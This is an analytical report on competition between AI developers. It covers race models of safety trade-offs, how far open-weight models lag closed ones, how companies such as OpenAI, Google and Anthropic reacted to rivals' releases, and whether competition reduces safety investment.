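In the Armstrong model, a close race is very dangerous if every team knows every capability, because the team with the best score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to that model. Their racers are two states, but the mathematics would be the same for two companies. If k is a team's capability minus its safety level, team 1 wins with probability

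e<sup>mk₁</sup> / (e<sup>mk₁</sup> + e<sup>mk₂</sup>)

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

Suppose both teams know the gap, and each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The trade-off is the same as in the Armstrong model. For a team with safety s and a chance P of winning, a small cut ε in safety gains smP(1 − P)ε and costs Pε. These are equal when

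s = 1/(m(1 − P))

up to a maximum of 1. The likelier a team is to win, the more care it takes. Solving this for both teams gives the following risks of disaster:

| Capability gap | m = 4 | m = 10 | No luck (Armstrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 76% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% | 0% |

An entrant that narrows the gap from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the risk by 9 percentage points if m is 4, and by 18 if m is 10. Most of the increase comes from the leader, which becomes less careful as its lead shrinks. With m = 10, the leader's safety level is 0.90 when it is a full point ahead and 0.20 in a tie. The laggard's safety level is lower when it is a full point behind (0.11) than in a tie, but it then wins only 11 percent of the time.

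A team that knows only its own capability has to guess the gap between itself and its rival. Learning the actual gap makes the race less intense if the gap is large and more intense if it is small. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main calculated example, learning the gap makes the race less intense on average when m is below 6 and more intense when m is above 6.

Decisiveness can rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough that the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this made the American government more willing to put speed before safety. If AI progress becomes similarly predictable, a race in which developers can see that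 they are nearly tied would become more dangerous.

They also give examples of how states react when the gap is visible and when it is hidden. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in full view of the world in October 1957, and the United States launched its own within four months. The Soviet leadership boasted about its long-range missiles but hid how many it had. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States sped up instead of giving up. By 1961, when the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, it had 40 of its own.

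The missile race shows that a country that thinks it is far behind may race harder. But that country needed missiles to deter an attack even if it couldn't get them first, a motive the model leaves out. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they can't serve as a test of it.

### When a laggard gambles

In the table above, disaster is least likely when the gap is wide, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a gap can make disaster more likely.

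The model has two players and three levels of knowledge. In each period, a player can use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Both players learn at the same average rate, but chance determines who reaches the next level first. A player at the top level can win without risk. A disaster lowers each player's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which again stands for enmity.

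Suppose the leader is at level two, the laggard is at level one, and learning is very slow. The leader uses a basic version of the technology, and each of its attempts has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster, either of which ends the race. The laggard can build the same version but understands it less well, so each of its attempts has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster.

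Someone's attempt will eventually end the race. The laggard loses 0.01 + 0.13e on average from each attempt by the leader, and 0.11 from each attempt of its own. It therefore gambles if e is above 0.77, because the leader's attempts then hurt it more than its own do.

If e is lower, only the leader makes attempts, and the risk that the race ends in disaster is about 7 percent. If e is higher, both players make attempts and the risk is 43 percent. The risk would drop back to 7 percent if the laggard caught up, because the laggard would then understand the technology as well as the leader does.

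A laggard with no chance of winning would never gamble, however hostile it was. If the basic version had only a 12 percent chance of ending the race, with the same chances of disaster, the laggard would gamble only if its hostility, e, was above 0.91. Stafford and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous laggard is both hostile and fairly capable. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits, and the risk goes up if it catches up.

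Laggards take more risks than leaders in both models. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a laggard that is far behind rarely wins despite the risks it takes, so those risks do little harm. In the other model, a laggard's attempt can end the race as easily as the leader's. This assumption fits a system that could cause a disaster wherever somebody runs it, but it fits less well if a developer needs the best AI system to win.

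Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one of their examples, where e is 0.3, the laggard withholds its most powerful version if using it carries a risk of more than about 17 percent. If safety research lowers the risk to just below that, both players use their most powerful versions, and the total risk jumps. An incumbent that published its safety methods could therefore lead an entrant to deploy a system it would otherwise have withheld, although a large enough improvement would still make everyone safer.

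The players in this model can't change how fast they learn. They gamble by deploying early, so the model can explain why an incumbent would rush out a risky system to beat a laggard, but not why it would speed up its research.

### Gaps that close in months

Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, so an entrant can start from one instead of training its own. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed-model developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real gaps could be longer.

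Other measures give different answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponded to eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag on cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen.

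In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, as reported in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). General benchmarks don't measure hacking skill, so the release doesn't show that Amodei was wrong. Barry's top-ranked open-weight model on cybersecurity was also Chinese, and its lag was still within Amodei's range.

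Followers have stayed close without taking the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power do this. They can copy published or leaked methods, but they still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leaders keep improving. They can also use *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. This may cut the computing power they need several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation may not be the main reason they keep up. The AI newsletter Interconnects judged that it played at most a small part in Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3.

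The leader can restrict distillation by keeping its best models private. Followers would then lose a source of training data, but they would also know less about how far ahead the leader is.

Aghion and colleagues' theory predicts that incumbents at the front will react little to a rival one step behind, but that companies in the middle, which such a rival could overtake, will react more strongly.

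But the theory assumes that customers buy only from the best producer. In AI, many customers accept a slightly older model at a lower price. One software executive told Axios that the use of open-weight models had surged because the leading models were "too expensive". If a cheap rival can match a new model within three months, the leader can charge a high price for only about that long. This gives the leader a reason to release the next model sooner, but also makes each model less profitable. The figures on lags can't show which effect is stronger.

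The leading closed developers are also nearly level, and their order changes quickly. According to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's index in October 2026. The next month, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record that put Anthropic about four months of progress ahead.

A company that orders a data centre today can't know whether it will be ahead or behind when the building is ready, so the current gap should have little influence on that decision. The gap matters more for choices that take effect within weeks, such as when to release a finished model, how many chips to move into research and how long to spend on safety tests.

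## What AI companies did when a rival appeared

Most reactions reporters have documented came within weeks of a rival's move. Companies released products early, reassigned staff and shortened their reviews. There is much less evidence on whether a rival made them improve their models faster, partly because research plans, unlike launches, are usually private.

### Anthropic and the chatbot it held back

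Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. According to *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*, a 2026 Reuters report published by Daily Sabah, many people at OpenAI took the departures as a rebuke to its chief executive, Sam Altman. But the first clear reaction described in that report came almost two years after the founding, when Altman heard that Anthropic had a product.

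Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*. In a 2026 podcast interview that NDTV reported, Amodei said the company had worried that a release would start an arms race.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 and a few chatbots in early 2023, and by November 2022 the model was nearly ready. In the middle of that month, an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. They updated an unreleased one that used an older model, and ChatGPT came out 13 days later. People with knowledge of the company said in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a February 2023 *New York Times* article carried by Khaleej Times, that some executives had feared a rival would release a chatbot first. The executives also wanted user feedback to help improve GPT-4.

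The people who spoke to Reuters three years later identified the rival as Anthropic. They said rumours of its project had spurred Altman on, and that OpenAI had at one point considered launching its assistant in March 2023. ChatGPT came out about three and a half months before that. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, as OpenAI had planned. If these accounts are right, the rumours brought ChatGPT's release forward by months but hardly changed the timing of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model.

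Both accounts rely on anonymous recollections, and in the earlier one the executives feared rival companies in general. Willison (2025), citing Forbes, wrote that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that nobody there was "that enamored by it". A rumour about a competitor can tip a decision that close, but so can many other factors.

Amodei thinks that "probably the world gained a few months" from Anthropic's restraint, and that the company gave up the lead in consumer AI. He was less sure in 2024, when he told Perrigo the decision was "not totally clear-cut". The Reuters account gives a reason for doubt, because it says OpenAI hurried in response to a product that Anthropic hadn't released. Holding a product back does less to slow a rival that already knows about it. OpenAI's reaction resembles the fear of missing out in Choi and colleagues' model,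 where a company releases early because it expects its rival to.

Anthropic's decision to release its model then depended on OpenAI's. When it released Claude in March 2023, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei said in the podcast that once the arms race had started, Anthropic could release its model too. At least on release dates, each company's early launch seems to have made the other more eager to launch.

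Later, the two companies reacted to each other mostly by changing what they worked on. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI put more resources into its own tool, Codex. Daily Sabah also described a race to the stock market. Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had filed to go public, and OpenAI followed a week later. OpenAI had already told some investors that it was aiming for a listing as early as September, so it may not have been reacting to Anthropic.

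### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI was already seven years old when it released ChatGPT, so Google was reacting to a new threat to its main business rather than to a new AI developer. Advertising brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on ads.

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. Grant and Metz, two *New York Times* reporters who obtained a memo and an audio recording, wrote in December 2022 that Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build AI prototypes and products until the company's conference in May. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for several meetings on AI strategy. According to Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, the company now planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023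 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features.

Google had begun some of this work before ChatGPT appeared. Its technology review council met less than two weeks after the launch and went through products that the company expected to show in May, and Google could not have planned all of them in that time. It had also built its own chatbot, LaMDA, and let a small number of people try it.

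Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on February 6, 2023, 68 days after OpenAI's launch. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, reported that Bard ran on LaMDA and went to selected testers first. Google released it to the public in March. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that without ChatGPT the company would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", because the product still had many problems. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quoted this as an admission that OpenAI had got there first. The remark also flatters Google by implying that the company was nearly ready.

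Google also cut the time it spent on approvals. It set up a fast track called "Green Lane" for reviews by the staff who check that its technology is fair and ethical, and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, according to slides described in Khaleej Times. Staff on Bard talked of "Bard speed". The Information reported that legal reviews of new features could start and finish in a day, and that a feature that might once have taken a quarter took a week. That speedup of about 13 times applies to adding features to an existing chatbot, and shorter legal reviews would not speed up the training of a frontier model by nearly as much.

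The change most likely to have affected research came in April 2023, when Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. The two labs had been building large models separately, each with its own claim on Google's chips, and Pichai presented the merger as a way to speed up progress. Google had announced a product built on an existing model about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, but the combined lab released the first of its new Gemini family of models in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT. It is unclear how much time the merger saved, if any, because nobody outside Google knows when the separate labs would have finished their next models.

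Google did much of this by reassigning staff. In January 2023, during the code red, it also announced about 12,000 job cuts, which Pichai said would align staff with the company's highest priorities. In December 2025, Altman said Google hadn't taken its code red very seriously, and that OpenAI would have been in real trouble if it had. Altman runs a competitor, so his account isn't neutral either, but Google didn't seriously alarm OpenAI until late 2025.

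### American companies after DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek said it had cost far less to train. Of the cases here, this is the closest to a new rival entering near the frontier, although DeepSeek had released earlier models.

Altman replied in public a week later and was unusually plain, for a chief executive, about speeding up because of a new rival. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* reported that he called R1 impressive, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and added "we will pull up some releases". He also promised "much better models", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025).

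The releases that Altman brought forward are harder to identify. BGR guessed that he meant o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already unveiled. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on January 31, eleven days after R1. But Altman had written on January 17, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in a couple of weeks, and it arrived on schedule. Without that earlier statement, the launch would probably have looked like a reaction to R1.

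OpenAI did react internally. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO*, reported Altman's later statement that DeepSeek had set off a code red there too. At the end of January, Altman also said that OpenAI needed a new open-source strategy and had been on the wrong side of history on openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'*, 2025). About six months later, in August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. This was a real change that followed a new rival, but giving away a model may help competitors more than it speeds up the company's own research.

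Investors first feared that if a small company like DeepSeek could match o1 cheaply, the incumbents might be spending too much on chips. One venture capitalist told Fortune (2025) that the episode was "a gut check relative to valuations". Altman resisted the idea that future advances would be cheaper to produce, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*.

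The big companies' budgets didn't shrink after DeepSeek released R1, but the timing of their announcements is weak evidence that they were responding to it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on February 4 that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, and two days later Amazon put its figure at about $100 billion. Both companies announced these figures with their annual results, which come out at that time every year. Microsoft had given its figure of $80 billion on January 3, before R1's release. Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build data centres, became public on January 21, one day after R1, but a project of that size must have been arranged earlier.

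Meta's case is less clear. It announced spending of $60 billion to $65 billion on January 24, after R1's release but before the stock market fell, and raised the range in April. DeepSeek may have influenced the increase, but so may equipment prices or the success of Meta's advertising. The budgets count against the view that a cheap new rival would make incumbents cut back, but they don't show whether the incumbents sped up or kept to their existing plans.

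### OpenAI's alarm over an old rival

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a code red at OpenAI. Google had been developing AI since before OpenAI existed, so this can't have been a reaction to a new entrant. The case is still useful because OpenAI's response closely resembles the reactions to entrants.

Altman ordered eight weeks of concentrated work on ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising and shopping features. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, ten days after his memo, and a new image model the following week. People familiar with OpenAI's plans called GPT-5.2 the company's first response to Gemini 3, according to Warren's *OpenAI to Release GPT-5.2 Next Week in Response to Google's Gemini 3*.

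OpenAI's executives told reporters that this was incorrect. They said the company had been working on the model for "many months" and had several releases under way at once, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Customers had also been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that this would mean OpenAI had finished the model before Altman declared the code red. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said the extra resources had helped with the release but were not the reason for its date.

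These accounts are compatible if GPT-5.2 was already finished and the code red only affected the last steps before launch. Training the model took months, so Gemini 3 can't have prompted OpenAI to build it. The code red may have brought the launch forward by days or weeks. It could have sped up OpenAI's next model by more than that, or delayed it if researchers had to stop long-term work to fix ChatGPT, but there isn't enough evidence in the reports to tell.

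Code reds seem to be fairly ordinary at OpenAI. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, described them as a way to focus staff on one topic and said the company had declared several, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Altman expected one or two a year "for a long time". Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reported that he said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and that he hoped to end the code red in January.

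If established rivals already prompt a company to declare a code red once or twice a year, a new entrant may not add many more. A code red takes people off other projects, and a company can only do that so often before it has no other projects to take them from. One more rival might then change which competitor staff worry about without making them work any faster over the whole year.

### Companies that gave way

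Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build a personal chatbot. In March 2024 it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses.

In patent-race models, a company quits because it has fallen too far behind in technology. Inflection doesn't fit that very well if its claims about its AI model were accurate. It was behind in customers and money, and it faced ever more expensive training runs against companies with much larger incomes. A technology gap of a few months can force a company in that position to quit, but would do little harm to Google.

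Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, worked on Google's chatbot technology before leaving the company in 2021. Google later used some of that technology in Bard, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed Character.AI's models. Character.AI said it would rely more on models made by others, and Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

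Apple never led the AI race, but it had been developing its own models and had more money than almost any other company. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. Apple could rely on a rival's model because it makes most of its money from devices, whereas a company like OpenAI, whose product is the model, would be giving up its business.

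All three companies gave way to established companies or became their customers. Inflection and Character.AI were recent entrants, and none of the three was a frontier incumbent that a newcomer drove out. These cases show that companies do leave the race, which the Armstrong model doesn't allow. They also make the leaders' behaviour easier to misread, because when weaker developers disappear, only those with the means and the desire to keep going are left to observe.

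### A newer entrant, and Google in autumn 2026

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. Dozens of OpenAI's top researchers left for it or for Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, according to Goldman. But Altman's alarm that December was mainly about Google, and no OpenAI release that year has a clear link to Murati's company. Its first product, which came out in October 2025, helped customers adapt open-weight models and didn't compete with ChatGPT.

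The visible reaction was in hiring, when OpenAI rehired two of Thinking Machines' co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, in January 2026. This fits the argument that an entrant affects incumbents by bidding for scarce researchers before it has anything to sell. Losing dozens of researchers probably slowed OpenAI a little at first, even if it was as eager as ever to go fast.

No new rival prompted Google's four Gemini 4 releases in autumn 2026, although they look more like a company speeding up. The first came out about four weeks before Claude Fable 5.2 set its record, so that record can't have started the series. Google credited its progress to extra computing power and investment, which it may have added to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, it must have acted months before October, because it had to train the models first.

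### Why a quick reply proves little

Companies now release models so often that one launch will usually come soon after another by chance. A company that releases a model every eight weeks and ignores its rivals has a 50 percent chance of releasing one in the four weeks after any given rival launch. With three such companies on unrelated schedules, the chance that at least one does so is 88 percent. The head of an AI testing company told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet on OpenAI to follow soon, and vice versa. They would win many of those bets even if neither company reacted to the other. In autumn 2026, Google's releases came about 12 days apart on average, so a Gemini model would have come soon after almost anything a rival did.

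Reporters and readers also remember the dramatic reactions, so a list of famous code reds leaves out the rivals that nobody reacted to and makes reactions look more common than they are. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. Meta then withdrew another language model, Galactica, after three days. Neither release seems to have alarmed competitors, and the two made some OpenAI employees doubt that a chatbot was worth releasing. You.com and Perplexity were offering search engines with chatbots by January 2023, but Google declared its code red in response to ChatGPT.

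A new method or cheaper chips can make several companies speed up together. OpenAI showed in 2024 that reasoning models worked, and within months DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google were all building them. DeepSeek then published a paper on how it had trained R1. If American companies improved their reasoning models faster in 2025, they may have been responding to DeepSeek as a competitor, or they may have learned from its paper. In the second case, they would have sped up even if a university had published the paper.

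What executives say about their motives is valuable evidence, but they have reasons both to emphasise competition and to deny it. A threatening rival helps a chief executive persuade staff to drop their favourite projects, and it can also help to raise money. OpenAI was counting on another $100 billion when Altman declared his code red. But a company doesn't want customers to think it rushed a product. The day Simo told reporters GPT-5.2 had been in development for months, OpenAI faced a new lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide.

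Amodei's account of holding back Claude also suits Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful company. Hindsight is somewhat less likely to have distorted his account, because Anthropic published the main facts in March 2023, when it had much less to gain from the story. But Anthropic explained the decision then as a choice to put safety research first. Amodei's estimate of the months gained came years later, as did Pichai's estimate of when Google would have launched.

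### Comparing plans with what happened

An incumbent's plans from before the rival's move are a much better guide than its explanations afterwards. For a few releases, there is at least a rough record of them:

| Release | Rival's move | Earlier plan | What happened | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Rumours of Claude, November 2022 | March 2023 was one option | November 30, 2022 | About 3.5 months earlier |
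| GPT-4 | Rumours of Claude, November 2022 | Early 2023 | March 14, 2023 | None visible |
| Bard | ChatGPT, November 2022 | A few months later, as Pichai recalled in 2025 | February to March 2023 | Perhaps a few months earlier |
| o3-mini | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | About the end of January 2025 | January 31, 2025 | None visible |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3, November 2025 | No public date, but customers were already testing it | December 11, 2025 | Days or weeks at most |

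Only Altman's remark about o3-mini was public before the rival's move. People described the other plans only afterwards. If their accounts are accurate, the two large changes both involved chatbots built on models the companies already had, while the newer models came out roughly when they would have anyway. This pattern would make sense if companies can change a launch date quickly but need much longer to change the pace of research.

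A company may have reacted even where the reaction is listed as "None visible." Big technical projects often run late. If OpenAI's models usually slipped by two months and GPT-4 arrived on time, somebody had sped it up. A proper comparison would require data on how late each company's projects normally are.

A researcher could start by collecting incumbents' plans before the next entrant appears. The most useful plans would cover when training runs start and end, chip orders, and how many staff and chips each company assigns to research. Companies won't publish these, but they could share them confidentially with an auditor. Dated public forecasts of when each company will reach a given benchmark score would be an easier substitute to collect. Because these forecasts would be based on capability, a company couldn't appear to speed up just by splitting one advance into three launches.

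The researcher would then compare incumbents that the entrant threatens a lot with those it threatens less. Suppose two companies should each finish their next model in 11 months, allowing for the usual delays. An entrant goes after the first company's customers but not the second's. The first company finishes in nine months and the second in ten. If cheaper chips saved each company one month, competition from the entrant saved the first company another month.

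But the second company may have hurried because the first one did. In that case some or all of its extra month is also due to the entrant, and the effect on the first company is between one and two months. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they all watch each other, it is hard to find one that the entrant doesn't affect.

The timing of the entry matters too, because the conditions that let an entrant in also help incumbents. The best cases would be entrants delayed for an unrelated reason, such as a fire at a data centre or a court case over who owns the company's code. If incumbents' progress changed when the entrant arrived rather than when it had been due, that would be good evidence that they were reacting to the entrant itself. One such case wouldn't be enough, because a single training run can go unusually well or badly for reasons that have nothing to do with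 the entrant.

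## Whether faster rivals lead to less safety work

A company that brings a launch forward by three months may have worked harder, dropped other projects or tested less. Of these, only testing less cuts its *safety investment*, the money, computing power, staff and time it spends on making a system safe rather than on finishing it sooner. A new entrant could therefore lead incumbents to speed up, cut safety investment or do both.

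A faster rival may lead a company to spend less on safety. A more careful rival may lead it to spend more, which would make the companies' safety investments strategic complements. The company may instead rely on the rival's care and spend less itself, which would make the investments substitutes. An entrant that is both fast and careful may give incumbents reasons both to cut safety spending and to raise it.

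### Budgets, customers and shared disasters

The simplest reason a faster rival might lead a developer to do less safety work is that the developer's computing budget is fixed. Suppose an incumbent has 100 units of computing power for research and puts 80 into capabilities and 20 into safety. A faster rival makes it want to raise capabilities by 5 percent, to 84. If it can't get more chips, safety falls to 16, a cut of 20 percent. The percentage cut to safety is larger than the percentage rise in capabilities because safety started with the smaller share. If the company can buy 5 more units, it can raise capabilities to 84 and safety to 21.

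If the companies' speeds are strategic substitutes, the incumbent slows down when its rival speeds up. This frees some of the incumbent's chips for safety work, although the incumbent may prefer to use them to serve customers.

If customers choose partly on safety, a company may respond to its rival's safety spending. When two companies divide a market in proportion to that spending, they have the same incentives as in the earlier contest over speed. An entrant that spent about as much on safety as the incumbents would therefore lead them to spend more, but one so far ahead that they had little hope of winning its customers would lead them to spend less.

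A disaster that would hit every company also connects their safety work. Suppose an incumbent can raise the chance that its own system is safe from 80 to 90 percent, and that the two companies' failures are independent. The benefit depends on the rival's care and on whether one failure is enough to cause the disaster:

| Chance that the rival's system is safe | Fall in disaster risk if one failure is enough | Fall in disaster risk if both must fail |
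|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 1 point |

If one system's failure is enough to cause a disaster, safety investments are complements, because each company's precautions are worth more when its rival is careful too. A careless entrant then makes an incumbent's precautions less worthwhile, since the disaster may well happen anyway. If both systems must fail, perhaps because either company could detect and stop an attack by the other's system, a careful rival makes the incumbent's precautions less valuable, and the incumbent can free-ride on the rival's care.

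Both cases probably exist in AI. A company that guards its own dangerous model can't prevent a disaster caused by somebody else's, which fits the middle column. Published safety research is closer to the right-hand column, because once one company has found a good way to detect deception in a model, the others can use it without repeating the work. A rival that runs its own systems carefully might therefore encourage others to be careful, while one that publishes a lot of safety research might lead them to do less of their own.

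Safety choices are also complements in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but only because taking fewer precautions makes a team faster. The model therefore can't separate the effect of a rival's speed from the effect of the rival's carelessness.

### Customers who pay for accidents

Some customers have a direct interest in safe AI because they bear the losses when it goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and it pays any penalty. The AI company bears none of these losses, but it can charge more for a safer model.

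The AI company first decides how much safety training to do. It then agrees a fee with each agency. The agencies add safety training of their own and compete for travellers. An agency's cost per booking, apart from the fee, is

a + b/S<sup>β</sup>

where S is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, including the AI company's contribution. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, while b measures the cost of the accidents that training can prevent and β measures how quickly training prevents them.

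An agency keeps adding data until another unit costs as much as it saves. If one unit costs λ and a small rise in the cost per booking lowers the agency's profit at a rate A, the best amount is

S = (βbA/λ)<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>

Competition leads agencies to choose more safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from the others, which helps that agency but not the industry. In Tsoy's formulas, with β = 1 and services halfway between unrelated and perfect substitutes, two agencies each choose 15 percent more safety than would maximise their joint profit, and five each choose 53 percent more.

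However, each agency has less business to protect when there are more agencies. With the same numbers, each of five agencies chooses 17 percent less safety than each of two. More competition can therefore make each agency less safe and also widen the gap between what the agencies spend and what would maximize their joint profits.

In this model, an agency's safety investment doesn't depend on what its competitors invest, so the agencies' investments are neither complements nor substitutes. This result comes from an approximation that assumes the savings from AI and the costs of accidents are both small. The AI company's safety work, however, replaces the agencies' own. The agencies cut one unit of training for every useful unit the company adds, so the total stays the same until they have stopped training, and only then rises.

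The AI company may do too little safety training because it pays the full cost but recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more of this training, but each one bargains alone.

Tsoy also considered a market with several AI suppliers. An agency that can switch suppliers can bargain for a lower fee, but the amount of safety training doesn't change. This result requires switching to be costly, since otherwise the suppliers would undercut each other until none made a profit. So a new AI company would lower the incumbents' prices without changing their safety work. If the agencies switched to an open-weight model instead, safety would generally be lower, because the agencies would lose the supplier's extra training.

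This is a good reason to doubt that competition always makes AI less safe, but it covers only some kinds of safety. Tsoy left out catastrophic risks and studied smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Tsoy's model also doesn't include a race, so a faster rival can't force anyone to skip training. A travel agency will pay to stop its chatbot from inventing refund rules. The agency has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same AI model to attack a hospital, unless the law makes somebody in the supply chain liable.

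### Rushed work on proteins

Some of the best evidence on how racing affects quality comes from biologists who determine the shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with standard measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, and teams are usually secretive about what they are working on.

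Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 of these structures. They estimated how promising each project had looked by predicting its citations from facts scientists knew before starting, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th.

The promising projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely than the unpromising ones to involve a race between teams, an increase of about 60 percent. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner than unpromising projects, which took about 1.8 years. The promising structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

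Allowing for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the gap probably isn't mainly due to promising proteins being harder to work on. Careless scientists choosing the most popular projects can't be the whole explanation either, because the same senior scientist tended to produce lower-quality work on promising projects than on unpromising ones.

Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they had less reason to care about being first. They spent slightly longer on promising structures than on unpromising ones, and the drop in quality on promising structures was much smaller than for other scientists. Comparing the two kinds of scientist suggests that competition shortened promising projects by over four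 months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The true effect on quality could be larger, since the publicly funded groups may also have felt some pressure to be first.

In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists how they would handle a hypothetical project. They told a randomly chosen group that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and told the rest that this was unlikely. The first group planned to finish in 11 months, and the second in 17. Yet the first group scored only 3.4 percent lower on an index of the checks they would carry out before submitting a paper. The gap was somewhat larger, at 5 to 10 percent, for repeating the main experiments and running additional ones.

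This is the clearest evidence that expecting a rival causes people to hurry, because the scientists were randomly assigned which description to read. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found broadly similar effects in other fields of science. It is less clear how much care the scientists would give up in practice, because they may not want to admit that they would skip checks, even in an anonymous survey.

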